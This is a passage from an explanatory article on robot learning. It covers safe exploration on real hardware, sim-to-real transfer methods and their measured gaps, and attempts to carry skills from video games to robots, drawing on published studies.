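The researchers tried this on three tasks. The robot never fell while learning an energy-saving walk or a "catwalk" gait with its left and right feet close together. It fell four times while learning to balance on two diagonally opposite feet. The researchers had already trained the balancing policy in simulation because that task needed more practice than the others.

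The fall counts are less impressive given how often the recovery policy was active. On the energy-saving walk, its use dropped from 20% to almost nothing, so by the end the learner was walking safely by itself. On two-leg balance, its use dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so the low number of falls in that task is mainly evidence about the recovery policy. Removing the policy after training would probably have led to many more falls.

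The method also needs a recovery policy, and Wu and colleagues point out that this one was trained in simulation. The Google team then adjusted the trigger set on the real robot, using random actions, until it stopped the robot from falling. Yang acknowledges that the team tuned parts of the switching rule by hand and that their theoretical analysis ignores uncertainty about the environment.

Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, set out a stricter version of the same idea. They define a safe set $\mathbb{S}$ and a smaller region $\mathbb{L}$ inside it where the agent may explore:

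$$\mathbb{S} = \{s : -c < Cs < c\}, \qquad \mathbb{L} = \{s : -\eta c < Cs < \eta c\}, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1$$

Here $s$ is the robot's state, the matrix $C$ picks out the quantities that matter for safety, and $c$ contains their limits. If the robot must never tilt more than 30 degrees and $\eta$ is 0.6, the learner has control up to 18 degrees, where a controller based on a physical model takes over. The switch happens early because sensors, computation and motors all take time, and a controller that waited until 30 degrees would act too late.

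The learner also trains on this controller's rescues. The system stores them separately from the learner's own experience, and the learner trains on more of them the closer the robot is to its limits. Near-falls are rare in ordinary training data, so random sampling would include few of them.

Under the paper's definition, the teacher is safe only if it keeps the robot inside $\mathbb{S}$ throughout each rescue, uses only permitted actions, and returns the robot to $\mathbb{L}$ at the end. This is hard to guarantee on, say, an icy pavement. Mao and colleagues criticise earlier systems for assuming that the backup controller is safe even when its model is badly wrong. Their own teacher updates in real time to deal with conditions such as ice, and they tested the system in simulation and on a real four-legged robot.

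### Practice in a crude simulator

A robot can also learn in simulation to move without damaging itself before it learns a task. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, did this with a two-armed robot on wheels. Each simulated scene took less than 20 minutes to build. One included a whiteboard but no ink, because erasable marks are hard to simulate.

In the first stage, the robot has no task. It earns reward for finding movements that each affect one thing, such as the position of its base or its contact with the table, while disturbing everything else as little as possible. It loses reward for collisions, excessive force, large actions and sudden changes of action. This stage produces a set of ready-made movements, each lasting many time steps.

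In the second stage, the real robot learns its task by choosing among these movements. It does not have to learn to control each motor, and it has already learned to avoid the most violent movements. If a movement turns out slightly differently on the real robot, the policy can learn to pick another one.

This second stage took 30,000 low-level actions, or 50 minutes at ten per second. Hu and colleagues compared SLAC with SERL, which learns from scratch on the real robot, and with RLPD, which continues on the real robot with data from a simulated version of the task. The table shows successes in ten trials after training and, in brackets, safety violations during training.

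| Task | SLAC | SERL | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiteboard | 9 (1) | 0 (8) | 4 (34) |
| Whiteboard with obstacle | 8 (4) | 0 (22) | 2 (37) |
| Table and tray | 9 (0) | 0 (6) | 3 (26) |
| Table and bag | 7 (0) | 0 (9) | 0 (33) |

RLPD had the most violations on every task, and nearly three times as many as SERL overall, even though it started with simulated data and SERL learned from scratch. Practice in simulation does not always make exploration on a real robot safer. The effect depends on what the robot practises. SLAC's first stage, for example, penalised dangerous movement directly.

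With only ten trials, nine successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 55% to over 99%. SLAC's five violations are far fewer than SERL's 45, but they occurred in three hours and 20 minutes of training, an average of one every 40 minutes. That rate may be acceptable in a laboratory, but in a home it would depend a great deal on what the robot hit.

### States a robot cannot leave

All these methods deal with the fact that a mistake can leave a robot unable to make the further trials it needs to learn, a problem that does not arise in games. In 2012 Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel pointed out that most theory about exploration relies on ergodicity, the assumption that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. If that is true, a bad action only wastes time, and it makes sense to try everything at least once. It is true in Pong because the game can be reset, but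 a robot that has snapped its leg cannot return to the state in which the leg was whole.

Researchers who train on hardware spend much of their effort making the assumption nearly true. In the 2016 grasping study, the bins had sloping sides so that objects could not get wedged in the corners. Wu and colleagues did not have such bins for one of their arms, so they tied the object to the gripper with string, and the arm learned to pull the string when the object got stuck. But when they tried a standard algorithm on the A1 for comparison, the robot's legs locked together and somebody had to free it.

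An agent cannot find out by trial and error which states are impossible to leave, because it will be stuck in the first one it enters. That knowledge has to come from outside the learning process, such as from joint limits set by an engineer, a physical model, a simulator or a person watching the robot. Each of these sources can be wrong about some states, and the robot gets broken in those states.

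Wear is also irreversible, though it happens more slowly. Wu and colleagues list it as the first limitation of their work, because after many hours of training a robot may need repair. Wear also changes the robot slightly between the start and end of training.

The counts of falls and violations in these studies are therefore a rough guide to danger. An A1 in a plastic shell can fall onto a foam mat repeatedly without damage, while a single fall by a full-sized humanoid on a staircase could injure someone. Measuring how often learned behaviour hurts people would require incident reports from robots at work, which laboratory experiments cannot replace. Safety practice may also be lagging, since Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards were not being adapted as fast as the technology was advancing.

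### The argument that real data has no substitute

Sergey Levine, who worked on both grasping projects and on *A Walk in the Park*, has argued for many years that robots should learn from real experience despite these difficulties. In the 2016 paper, Levine and colleagues wrote that data from robots doing real jobs would be the best possible training data because it is the most similar to what the robots will meet later. Smith and colleagues add that a policy trained in simulation is limited to situations that its designers thought to include.

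In a 2025 essay, Levine extended the argument to surrogate data, his term for substitutes for a robot's own experience, such as simulation and videos of people. Somebody has to decide how the substitute corresponds to the real robot, and what the robot learns is reliable only where that correspondence holds. He accepts that such data can usefully supplement real experience, but not that it can replace it.

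The experiments partly support him. SLAC's robot learned to wipe off ink, which its simulator did not include, while policies trained only in simulation succeeded in at most four of ten trials on the same tasks. In QT-Opt, the last 28,000 grasps also improved the policy more than their number would suggest. Both the new and the older data were real, though, so this result shows the value of a policy's own experience over older data rather than the value of real data over simulated data.

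Levine's argument is much weaker for rare accidents. Bao and colleagues note that the disturbances a robot most needs to prepare for seldom happen during training on hardware. A large fleet at work would record millions of ordinary grasps and very few cases of a child running in front of the arm. More of those cases would make excellent training data, but it would be unethical to set out to collect them. The argument is therefore strongest for skills such as grasping, where a robot can fail often without serious harm. For failures that must not happen even once, engineers still need a substitute for real experience, and they have to find out how far they can trust it.

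## Experiments that move a policy from a physics simulator to a robot

According to Bao and colleagues, nearly all current research on robot walking trains the policy in a physics simulator and then runs it on the robot. Roboticists call this sim-to-real transfer, or zero-shot transfer if the policy gets no further training on the hardware. The lecture notes in Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* describe the basic method. Engineers build or choose a simulator, run many copies in parallel and train a policy in them by reinforcement learning. They compensate for the simulator's errors with randomisation, adaptation or measurements from the real robot, and then deploy the policy.

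Making up for the errors is the hard part, and the right method depends on where the errors come from.

### What simulators leave out

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to the robot's dynamics, its sensing, its actuation (the motors and their drive electronics) and the design of the whole system. The table gives a typical symptom for each, with dynamics split into three rows.

| Source | What the simulator leaves out or simplifies | Symptom on the robot |
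|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Surfaces deform under pressure, and friction changes with speed | An object slips out of a grip that held in simulation |
| Battery | Voltage drops under load and with age | The joints produce less torque than the movement needs |
| Wear and heat | Parts loosen and change stiffness | Performance drifts, and the robot may start to vibrate |
| Sensing | Lenses distort, depth readings go missing, and noise varies with motion and light | The robot fails to recognise an object or gets lost in a real room |
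| Actuation | Motors respond late and not quite in proportion to the command | Fast movements become jerky, late or unstable |
| System design | Messages get lost, and safety mechanisms intervene | The robot freezes, or the policy reacts badly to an intervention it never met in training |

The motors are a good example of how much a small omission can matter. Simulators often deliver whatever torque the policy asks for, immediately. Bao and colleagues give the equations for a real electric motor:

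$$\frac{di}{dt} = \frac{1}{L}\left(v - Ri - k_e\,\omega\right), \qquad \tau = k_t\, i$$

Here $v$ is the voltage, $i$ the current, $\omega$ the speed of rotation and $\tau$ the torque, while $L$, $R$, $k_e$ and $k_t$ are constants of the motor. The current takes time to build up after the voltage changes, so the torque lags. The term $k_e\,\omega$ opposes the applied voltage and grows with speed. If it cancels half the voltage, a 10% drop in battery voltage reduces the motor's steady torque by 20%. Training without these effects often produces policies that are too aggressive or badly timed. Bao and colleagues consider this a primary reason why policies that look stable in simulation fail on hardware.

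Safety measures can also widen the gap between simulator and robot. Engineers often program a virtual wall that a real arm may not cross, but leave it out of the simulator because there is nothing to protect there. The policy therefore has no training with the wall before it runs on the real arm.

Aljalbout and colleagues express the reality gap mainly as two averages, one for dynamics and one for perception:

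$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

$T$ gives the probabilities of the next state, $O$ gives those of the sensor readings, and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Both averages describe the environments, while the performance gap is the difference between one policy's expected returns in simulation and in reality. Two policies from the same simulator can therefore have very different performance gaps. If the simulated friction is too high, a policy that wraps the arm's fingers around a cup will work almost as well on the robot, but one that pinches the rim will drop the cup.

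### Why training widens the performance gap

An untrained policy encounters the simulator's errors only by chance. Training keeps the behaviour that scores best, which can include behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong.

In 2018 Fabio Muratore and colleagues described a statistical form of this problem, which they called simulation optimisation bias. Suppose that engineers train on $n$ randomly chosen versions of a simulator, and that $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is the average return over those versions of a policy with parameters $\theta$. Then

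$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{J}_n(\theta)\big].$$

On average, the score reported in training is at least as high as the best score any policy can achieve over the full range of simulator versions. This is because the policy chosen in training is the one that scores best on a sample of those versions, so it scores at least as well on that sample as the policy that is best overall.

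Suppose 100 policies would each succeed 70% of the time on the real robot, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by an independent random error with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The policy that looks best in the simulator will show a success rate of about 82% on average, but it will still succeed only 70% of the time on the robot. Using more versions of the simulator shrinks this overestimate but does not help with a mistake that every version shares.

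Some exploits are much cruder. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects many of them. Its cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which improve designs by random variation and selection, but reinforcement learning can exploit simulator errors in the same way. For example, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design controllers for a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. Some controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the program recorded it as zero. They received perfect scores, though they would have applied the full force to a real aircraft.

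In 2019 OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself whether or not it was on the ground.

Anyone watching a replay would notice an agent surfing on a box, but a grip that relies on slightly too much simulated friction looks normal until the real robot drops the cup. Benjamin Recht, who teaches machine learning and control at the University of California, Berkeley, warns in *Reticulating Splines* that fitting a simulator's quirks is a major danger even for linear systems, the simplest kind.

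### Measuring the robot

The most direct remedy is system identification, which means setting the simulator's parameters to match measurements of the real robot. Engineers send commands to the robot and record its motion. They replay the commands in the simulator and adjust masses, friction and delays until the simulated motion agrees with the recording. Bao and colleagues say that for two-legged robots, getting the mass and balance of each part right is often the most effective first step, because errors add up along the legs.

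Recht points out a limit to this method. Expensive robots always run with their built-in controllers switched on, to protect the machine and the people around it, and recordings made that way can fit more than one model. Suppose a joint's error from its target position follows

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad u_t = k\,x_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the controller's command. The recordings reveal only the sum $a + bk$. With $k = -0.5$, a joint with $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ halves its error at every step, and so does a joint with $a = 1.5$ and $b = 2$. Now a new policy responds more strongly, with $k = -1.5$. On the first joint the error still halves at every step, alternating in sign. On the second it grows by half each time, and the joint swings out of control.

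Engineers can tell the two joints apart by adding small test signals to the commands, if the hardware allows it. Otherwise they have a range of models that fit the data equally well but may behave very differently under the policy they are about to train.

### Learning the simulator's errors

When a simulator's equations are wrong, tuning its parameters won't fix them. Engineers can instead train a model on the differences between simulated and real motion and use it to correct the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues call this a learned residual model. Some of these models correct the states the simulator predicts, and others correct the actions that go into it.

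In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained walking policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose motors contain springs and are hard to model with equations. They recorded less than four minutes of movement, trained a neural network to predict each motor's torque, and used the network in the simulator in place of a motor model. With the resulting policy and no further training, the real robot ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record. Another policy enabled it to get up after a fall. When the researchers trained with idealised motors instead, the real robot's legs shook violently.

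Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, competed against three human champions in 2023. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues first trained its policy in simulation and flew the drone around the real track. They measured how the drone's accelerations and its camera-based position estimates differed from the simulated ones, added models of those differences to the simulator, and continued training the policy there. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

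The autonomous drone lost ten races, four after colliding with the other drone and four after hitting a gate. A policy can therefore be faster than a champion and still lose almost a third of its races to crashes. The corrections to the simulator were specific to the conditions in which the team collected the data, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that the vision system relied on the surroundings looking the same as they had in training.

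### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation takes a different approach to the errors. Engineers vary the simulator so widely that, they hope, the real world falls somewhere inside the range. For a robot arm that picks up cups, it works like this:

1. Choose the properties to vary, such as the cup's weight, the friction of the fingers, the motor delay and the lighting, and set a range for each.
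2. At the start of every episode, draw a random value for each property.
3. Run the policy without giving it those values.
4. After a batch of episodes, update the policy to raise its average return across all of them.
5. Repeat until the average stops improving, then try the policy on the real arm.

In 2019, OpenAI extended this method to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube. Its algorithm began with a single simulated environment and widened the range of each simulation setting when the policy did well at the edge of that range. Training used the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. In ten trials on the real hand, the best policy got at least halfway through the hardest scramble six times and finished it twice. The policy learned only to manipulate the cube, while a conventional program worked out which faces to turn and sensors inside the cube reported their angles.

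The engineers still have to choose the ranges and the probabilities within them. Recht asks what it would even mean to sample a surface's coefficient of friction, and which distribution would be right. He also warns about varying each property independently, because a system that looks stable under separate disturbances can be far from stable when several occur together. Cold weather, for example, weakens a robot's battery and thickens the grease in its gears at the same time.

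Averaging can also hide rare failures. If 2% of the simulated cups are wet and the policy drops them all, it can still score 98%. Engineers can train for the worst case instead, or have an adversary search for difficult settings. Recht notes that designing for the worst case produces cautious policies, which people dislike.

### A teacher that knows more than the robot

A simulator contains what researchers call privileged information, which no sensor on the robot can supply, such as the exact friction under each foot. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe how to use this information to train a walking robot. A teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning with nearly all the simulator's data, including terrain, friction and disturbances. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher, using only recent readings of its joint angles and body motion. To copy the teacher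 on slippery ground, the student has to infer that the ground is slippery from how its legs have just moved.

Joonho Lee and colleagues used this method on ANYmal in 2020. They trained the policy only on rigid simulated ground, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water.

The method depends on the student being able to infer what the teacher knows. When it can't, copying more examples helps little. Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *FetchMan* when they trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk up to a bowl and pick it up.

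Their teacher was a hand-written program with full access to the simulator. It performed the task in about 150,000 generated scenes, equal to 650 hours of robot time, which took about 40 hours to run on one graphics processor. The program tracked its current phase, such as reaching or closing the hand. The student received only two camera images and the robot's current joint and balance readings, with no memory of earlier ones, so it had to infer when to stop walking and start grasping. It often reached for the bowl from too far away. The student's success rate in simulation rose from 40% with 5,000 demonstrations to 67% with 50,000, and was still 67% with 150,000.

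The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a successful fetch and 0 otherwise. They reset the simulator to exactly the same state eight times and let the policy try the task from there, with a little random noise in its actions. Each attempt received a score relative to its group,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update makes the successful actions more likely. A group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails gives no such comparison, so the algorithm drops it.

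Reinforcement learning raised the success rate in simulation to 83%, but it barely helped a policy that started from only 5,000 demonstrations, because too many of that policy's groups contained only failures. The table compares simulation with zero-shot trials on the real robot. The last two rows are variants of the imitation policy.

| Policy | Success in simulation (100 trials) | Success on the robot | Robot trials |
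|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 67% | 56.7% | 30 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 83% | 73.3% | 30 |
| Imitation with a different image network | 42% | 0% | 10 |
| Imitation with absolute joint targets | 45% | 0% | 10 |

The main policy's success rate was about ten percentage points lower on the real robot than in simulation. On the robot, the policy trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in 22 of 30 trials, compared with 17 without it. That difference could easily be chance, although it is in the same direction as the larger difference in simulation.

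The results for the two variants are more worrying. One used a different pretrained network to process the camera images, and the other gave the joints fixed target angles instead of changes from their current position. In simulation they looked like weaker versions of a working policy, with success rates of 42% and 45%, but on the robot neither completed the task in ten trials. Zero successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, all the policies came from the same simulator, and nothing in the simulated success rates indicated that these two would do so badly on the robot.

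### Robot arms trained on simulated demonstrations

The largest recent transfer experiment, *MolmoB0T* (2026) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), trained policies to imitate 1.7 million simulated demonstrations generated by scripted planners. It used no reinforcement learning, but it tests the same step from simulator to hardware.

In four real settings at two institutions, each policy controlled a robot arm in 120 trials of picking up and placing objects. MolmoBot, the study's main policy, succeeded in 79.2% of its trials. π0.5, a leading policy trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded in 39.2%.

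The paper attributes the difference to the simulated data, but the model's design must also have mattered. The researchers used their data to train a second model with the design of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. This model did much better than π0 itself, which supports their case for the data, but it succeeded only 46.5% of the time, far below MolmoBot.

Opening doors was harder. A policy trained only for that task succeeded 77.7% of the time in simulation. On a real mobile robot, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults interfered with these tests, and nine trials are too few for a reliable success rate, but the results give no reason to expect a rate close to 77.7%.

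A success rate also leaves out how the robot failed. A hand that closes on empty air counts as one failure, and so does a hand that sweeps a bowl off the table. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that two policies with equal success rates can differ greatly in robustness, and that some of their failures can be critical in use. Researchers need separate tests to find out whether a policy that respected safety limits in simulation still respects them on hardware.

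### Why walking and flying transfer better than handling objects

In the bowl experiment, a ready-made controller handled the G1's walking and balance, so the policy only had to send it a desired speed and height. With this setup, the policy had to learn 15 commands instead of 29 joint torques, and the same controller ran in simulation and on the robot. Using the controller also meant that the policy could not brace the robot against a heavy object or widen its stance to reach further.

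Good walking controllers exist partly because floors are easy to simulate. In Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, explains that "the floor doesn't do anything." It stays still when a robot steps on it. A hammer, by contrast, moves in the hand, and its motion depends on forces and friction around the grip, so a policy trained in a slightly wrong simulation can learn a swing that fails on a real nail.

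A drone in flight touches no objects, and although the air around it is complicated, the Swift team could measure its effect on one drone and correct the simulator. Engineers can also measure one legged robot carefully and reuse those measurements for every policy they train. A kitchen, by contrast, contains hundreds of objects, each with its own weight, stiffness and friction, and someone has to supply a digital version of each. Rayyan and colleagues add that walking policies can work from a few simple sensor readings, while a robot that fetches things has to interpret camera images.

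The difference between walking and handling objects is one of degree. Bao and colleagues stress that small errors in friction or ground stiffness can topple a two-legged robot. MolmoBot's results show that a policy for picking up rigid objects can transfer quite well. Its simulator covers rigid objects and objects with hinges or sliding parts, such as doors and drawers, but not ropes, cloth or other things that change shape. Understanding AI argues that most economically valuable robot work resembles hammering more than walking. If so, the successes with walking are a poor guide to how soon robots will be able to do that work.

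### The dispute over fidelity

Recht says nobody knows how accurate a simulator has to be. More detail does not always help, and he cites a paper on automated driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car did as well as a more accurate one. But two systems that behave almost identically in tests can behave completely differently once a controller acts on them, as the two joints above did. In his words, a model "needs to be perfect in exactly the right places", and engineers usually cannot know in advance where those places are.

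When Ai2 released MolmoBot, its researchers hypothesized that making simulated environments, objects and camera conditions much more diverse would make up for the simulator's inaccuracy and close the gap between simulation and reality. Ranjay Krishna, who leads the team, described this in Ai2's announcement as a bet against the usual approach of adding more real data. The announcement also says that in Ai2's evaluations, diversity across environments and objects mattered more than repeating the same scenario.

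The experiments support this only in part. The team trained object-picking policies on different subsets of the data and tested each in 30 real trials. More demonstrations helped. More types of object helped in simulation, but on the real arm the benefit soon levelled off. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000, adding environments made little difference in simulation or on the real arm. The researchers suggest that varied shapes matter more than varied rooms, and they note that each environment already contained several rooms. MolmoBot's success shows that a large and varied simulated dataset can be enough for this task, but not that more variety would close the remaining gap.

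Another approach is to copy the particular place where the robot will work. *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (2024) presents RialTo, a system in which a user scans a real scene, marks its joints, such as a drawer's slide, and loads it into a simulator. Starting from about 15 demonstrations, RialTo then trains the policy there by reinforcement learning until it can cope with disturbances that the demonstrations did not include. The simulator has to represent only one scene, but Aljalbout and colleagues point out that it is hard to work out how a joint moves if nobody moves it during the recording.

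The roboticist Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, is highly confident that this route, from reality to a conventional simulator and back, will win. He expects robots to develop as language models did, first learning by imitation and then becoming more reliable through reinforcement learning. He argues that people cannot keep correcting a robot by hand for every new task, so it needs somewhere to practise. The bowl experiment fits his prediction that reinforcement learning will improve on imitation, though its scenes were generated rather than copied from real ones. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) also favours copying real scenes but claims that conventional simulators cannot do it consistently. World Labs has a commercial interest in that claim because it has developed a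 learned world model for the purpose.

Some of the disagreement comes from using simulators for different jobs. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), the computer scientist Nan Jiang recalls suggesting a simulator for a project on wireless networks. His collaborator objected that modelling the radio waves would be a huge research project. Jiang only wanted a crude simulator to check that the data collection, learning algorithm and evaluation worked together, and did not plan to use the resulting policy. Almost any simulator will do for that check, but a policy that will control a real robot arm near people needs a simulator that is accurate wherever an error could hurt someone.

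Engineers find many of the simulator's errors by trying the policy on the robot, so they can correct those errors only after they have affected the robot's behavior. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend finishing with a real-world evaluation, then adjusting the simulator and training again. Recht describes the same cycle more critically, as deploying a system, finding out what went wrong and adding a few thousand lines of code to the simulator.

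## Attempts to carry skills from video games and generated worlds to robots

Unlike those simulators, games made for people don't imitate a particular robot, but recordings of play are quick to collect. For *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 14 people recorded 335 hours of play across 31 games in a month. *D2E* compares this with DROID, a collection of robot recordings with about the same total length, which 50 people at 13 institutions took a year to collect.

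Whether games help a robot depends on what is supposed to carry over. Learning algorithms have carried over many times, and the ability to recognise things in images has done so with the help of real photographs. Evidence that general knowledge of how actions change a scene can carry over is recent and comes mostly from simulated robots. Control policies learned in games have so far not carried over to robots.

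### Learning algorithms

The best-known shared algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. It deals with a common problem in training, where one lucky or unlucky batch of experience changes the policy so much that it stops working. PPO compares the new policy with the one that collected the batch, using the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

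and adjusts the new policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big].$$

Here $A_t$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's average, and the clip function keeps the ratio within its two limits. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the old policy chose an action 10% of the time. The objective stops increasing in this round once the action's probability rises above 12% if it turned out better than average, or falls below 8% if it turned out worse.

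Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works whether the action is a joystick movement or a joint angle. Schulman and colleagues tested it on both Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 with PPO, and in 2018 OpenAI used the same algorithm and code to train a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. The hand that later turned a Rubik's cube and the racing drone Swift were also trained with PPO.

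OpenAI trained the robot hand's network from scratch, without using anything OpenAI Five had learned about Dota. It did reuse a training procedure that its engineers already knew how to run on a very large scale.

These robots all trained in simulators, which suits PPO because it uses each batch of experience for a few updates and then discards it. Discarding experience is wasteful on a physical robot. To teach the A1 to walk in 20 minutes, Smith and colleagues built on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores experience and learns from it repeatedly. A variant of soft actor-critic also trained Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that plays a racing game. Success in games shows that an algorithm can learn difficult tasks, but an engineer choosing one for a physical robot must also consider how much experience it needs.

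### Street scenes from Grand Theft Auto V

A program that interprets a car's camera images has to label every part of each image as road, pavement, pedestrian and so on. People used to label photographs by hand to train these programs, and labelling one image could take more than an hour.

In 2016 Stephan Richter and colleagues took about 25,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V, a game set in a detailed imitation of Los Angeles. Their software intercepted the commands the game sent to the graphics card and recorded which 3D shape, surface texture and shading program produced each patch of an image. Once a person labelled one patch as pavement, the software could apply that label wherever the same combination appeared in other images. Labelling the whole set took 49 hours, or about seven seconds per image.

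The researchers then trained recognition networks on game images together with photographs from CamVid, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. A network trained on the game images and a third of CamVid's training photographs was more accurate than one trained on all of CamVid's training photographs and no game images.

Game images can therefore replace much of the hand labelling, although this result still relied on some real photographs. The networks learned to tell a car from a wall by appearance, but their training data did not show how cars move, such as how they brake on a wet road.

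### General knowledge from recorded play

A robot also needs to know how actions change a scene, for example that a drawer must be open before anything can go into it. Several groups have tried to teach this by pre-training, which means training a model on one kind of data before fine-tuning it on the task it will perform. Their models learn from recordings of people playing video games, so the players do the trial and error.

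Choi and colleagues used 259 hours of their recordings, from 20 games, to train a billion-parameter model to predict the player's key presses and mouse movements. They also wanted to use YouTube videos, which do not show these inputs, so they trained a second model to infer them from the video frames, including frames from a tenth of a second after each input. This second model labelled another 1,055 hours of video.

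The researchers then fine-tuned the billion-parameter model for robot tasks, with and without the gameplay training. LIBERO and Meta-World are collections of simulated tasks for robot arms, and CANVAS tests navigation in simulated places such as an office and an orchard. In the test on a physical robot, an arm had to put a blue cube in a white box. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | No gameplay | Recorded play | Recorded play and YouTube |
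|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated) | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| Meta-World (simulated) | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| CANVAS (simulated) | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| Real arm | 70 | 80 | 80 |

The 96.6% for LIBERO and 83.3% for CANVAS in the paper's summary come from different versions of the model. The version that did best on LIBERO did no better at navigation than the model trained without gameplay. Choi and colleagues suggest that manipulating objects depends on precise human examples, while navigation benefits from a larger amount and variety of data.

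The YouTube labels may also be inaccurate. In an unfamiliar 2D game, the labelling model identified the right keys only about 28% of the time.

Most of the improvement on LIBERO came from its group of long, multi-step tasks, where success rose from 54.2% to 93.6%. The other three groups were already above 93% and gained between one and five points.

The paper concludes that what a model learns from digital play transfers effectively to real physical tasks. Its only physical evidence comes from the arm with the cube, which succeeded in 21 of 30 trials without gameplay training and 24 of 30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

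In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model designed for controlling robots on 223 hours of human gameplay recordings from the same collection. The model learned to predict the player's next second of inputs, and a separate video model supplied a training signal based on the next second of video. After identical fine-tuning on robot data, the model with gameplay training succeeded in 1,811 of 2,000 LIBERO trials, compared with 1,718 for the model without it.

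Results on individual tasks varied widely around that average. Of 40 tasks, 24 improved, 10 got worse and six stayed the same. Successes at putting two mugs on their plates rose from 14 to 30 out of 50, while successes at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24. The long tasks, which had improved so much in the earlier study, gained only 2.4 percentage points overall. This model already succeeded at 79.8% of them without gameplay, so the benefit may depend on how weak the starting model is.

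Shan and colleagues did not test a real robot. They point out that the model trained with gameplay had 12,400 more training updates than the comparison model, so the improvement might come partly from the extra training. Giving the comparison model as many extra updates on other data, such as ordinary video, would help separate the effect of gameplay from that of extra training. Each result comes from a single training run, and a second run might have improved different tasks.

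### Ten hours in a virtual kitchen

The best evidence from real robots comes from a game that researchers designed for this purpose. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Gameplay to Policy*, built a virtual-reality cooking game with recipes to follow, new cuisines to unlock and a branching story. Players use their bare hands, and the headset tracks 26 joints in each hand. The game has to check whether a player has finished each step of a recipe, so its records already divide the play into labelled actions.

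The researchers trained a small network on ten hours of play to predict from an image where a hand would take hold of an object (the contact point) and how far and in which direction the hand would then move and turn (the sub-goal). They gave these predictions as extra inputs to a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid with a two-fingered gripper, and trained the policy and the network together on ten demonstrations per task. An operator had recorded the demonstrations by controlling the robot remotely.

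The G1 then tried three tasks 20 times each. The policy succeeded in 30 of 60 trials without an additional network, 41 with the game-trained network, and 28 with a network of the same design that had not been trained on the game. This last condition was a control for the possibility that an additional network helped simply by making the policy larger. The game-trained network's lead of 13 successes over the control is more than chance would usually produce in 60 trials, though a repeat with newly trained policies would make the result more convincing.

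Game training helped most when the robot had few demonstrations of its own. In simulation, it added an average of 10 percentage points with five demonstrations per task and 4.3 points with 50. Ten hours of play therefore seem to substitute for some additional demonstrations, which are slow to collect.

This still differs from learning from ordinary video games, because the players moved their own hands to pick up, pour and ladle, and the robot's three tasks were of the same kinds. Recordings of people cooking in real kitchens might have helped as much, but the experiment did not compare the two. The players' hand movements did not control the robot. Li and colleagues describe the sub-goal as information for the policy rather than a target for the robot to reach, because it describes a human hand and the G1 has a gripper.

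### Why control policies stay in their games

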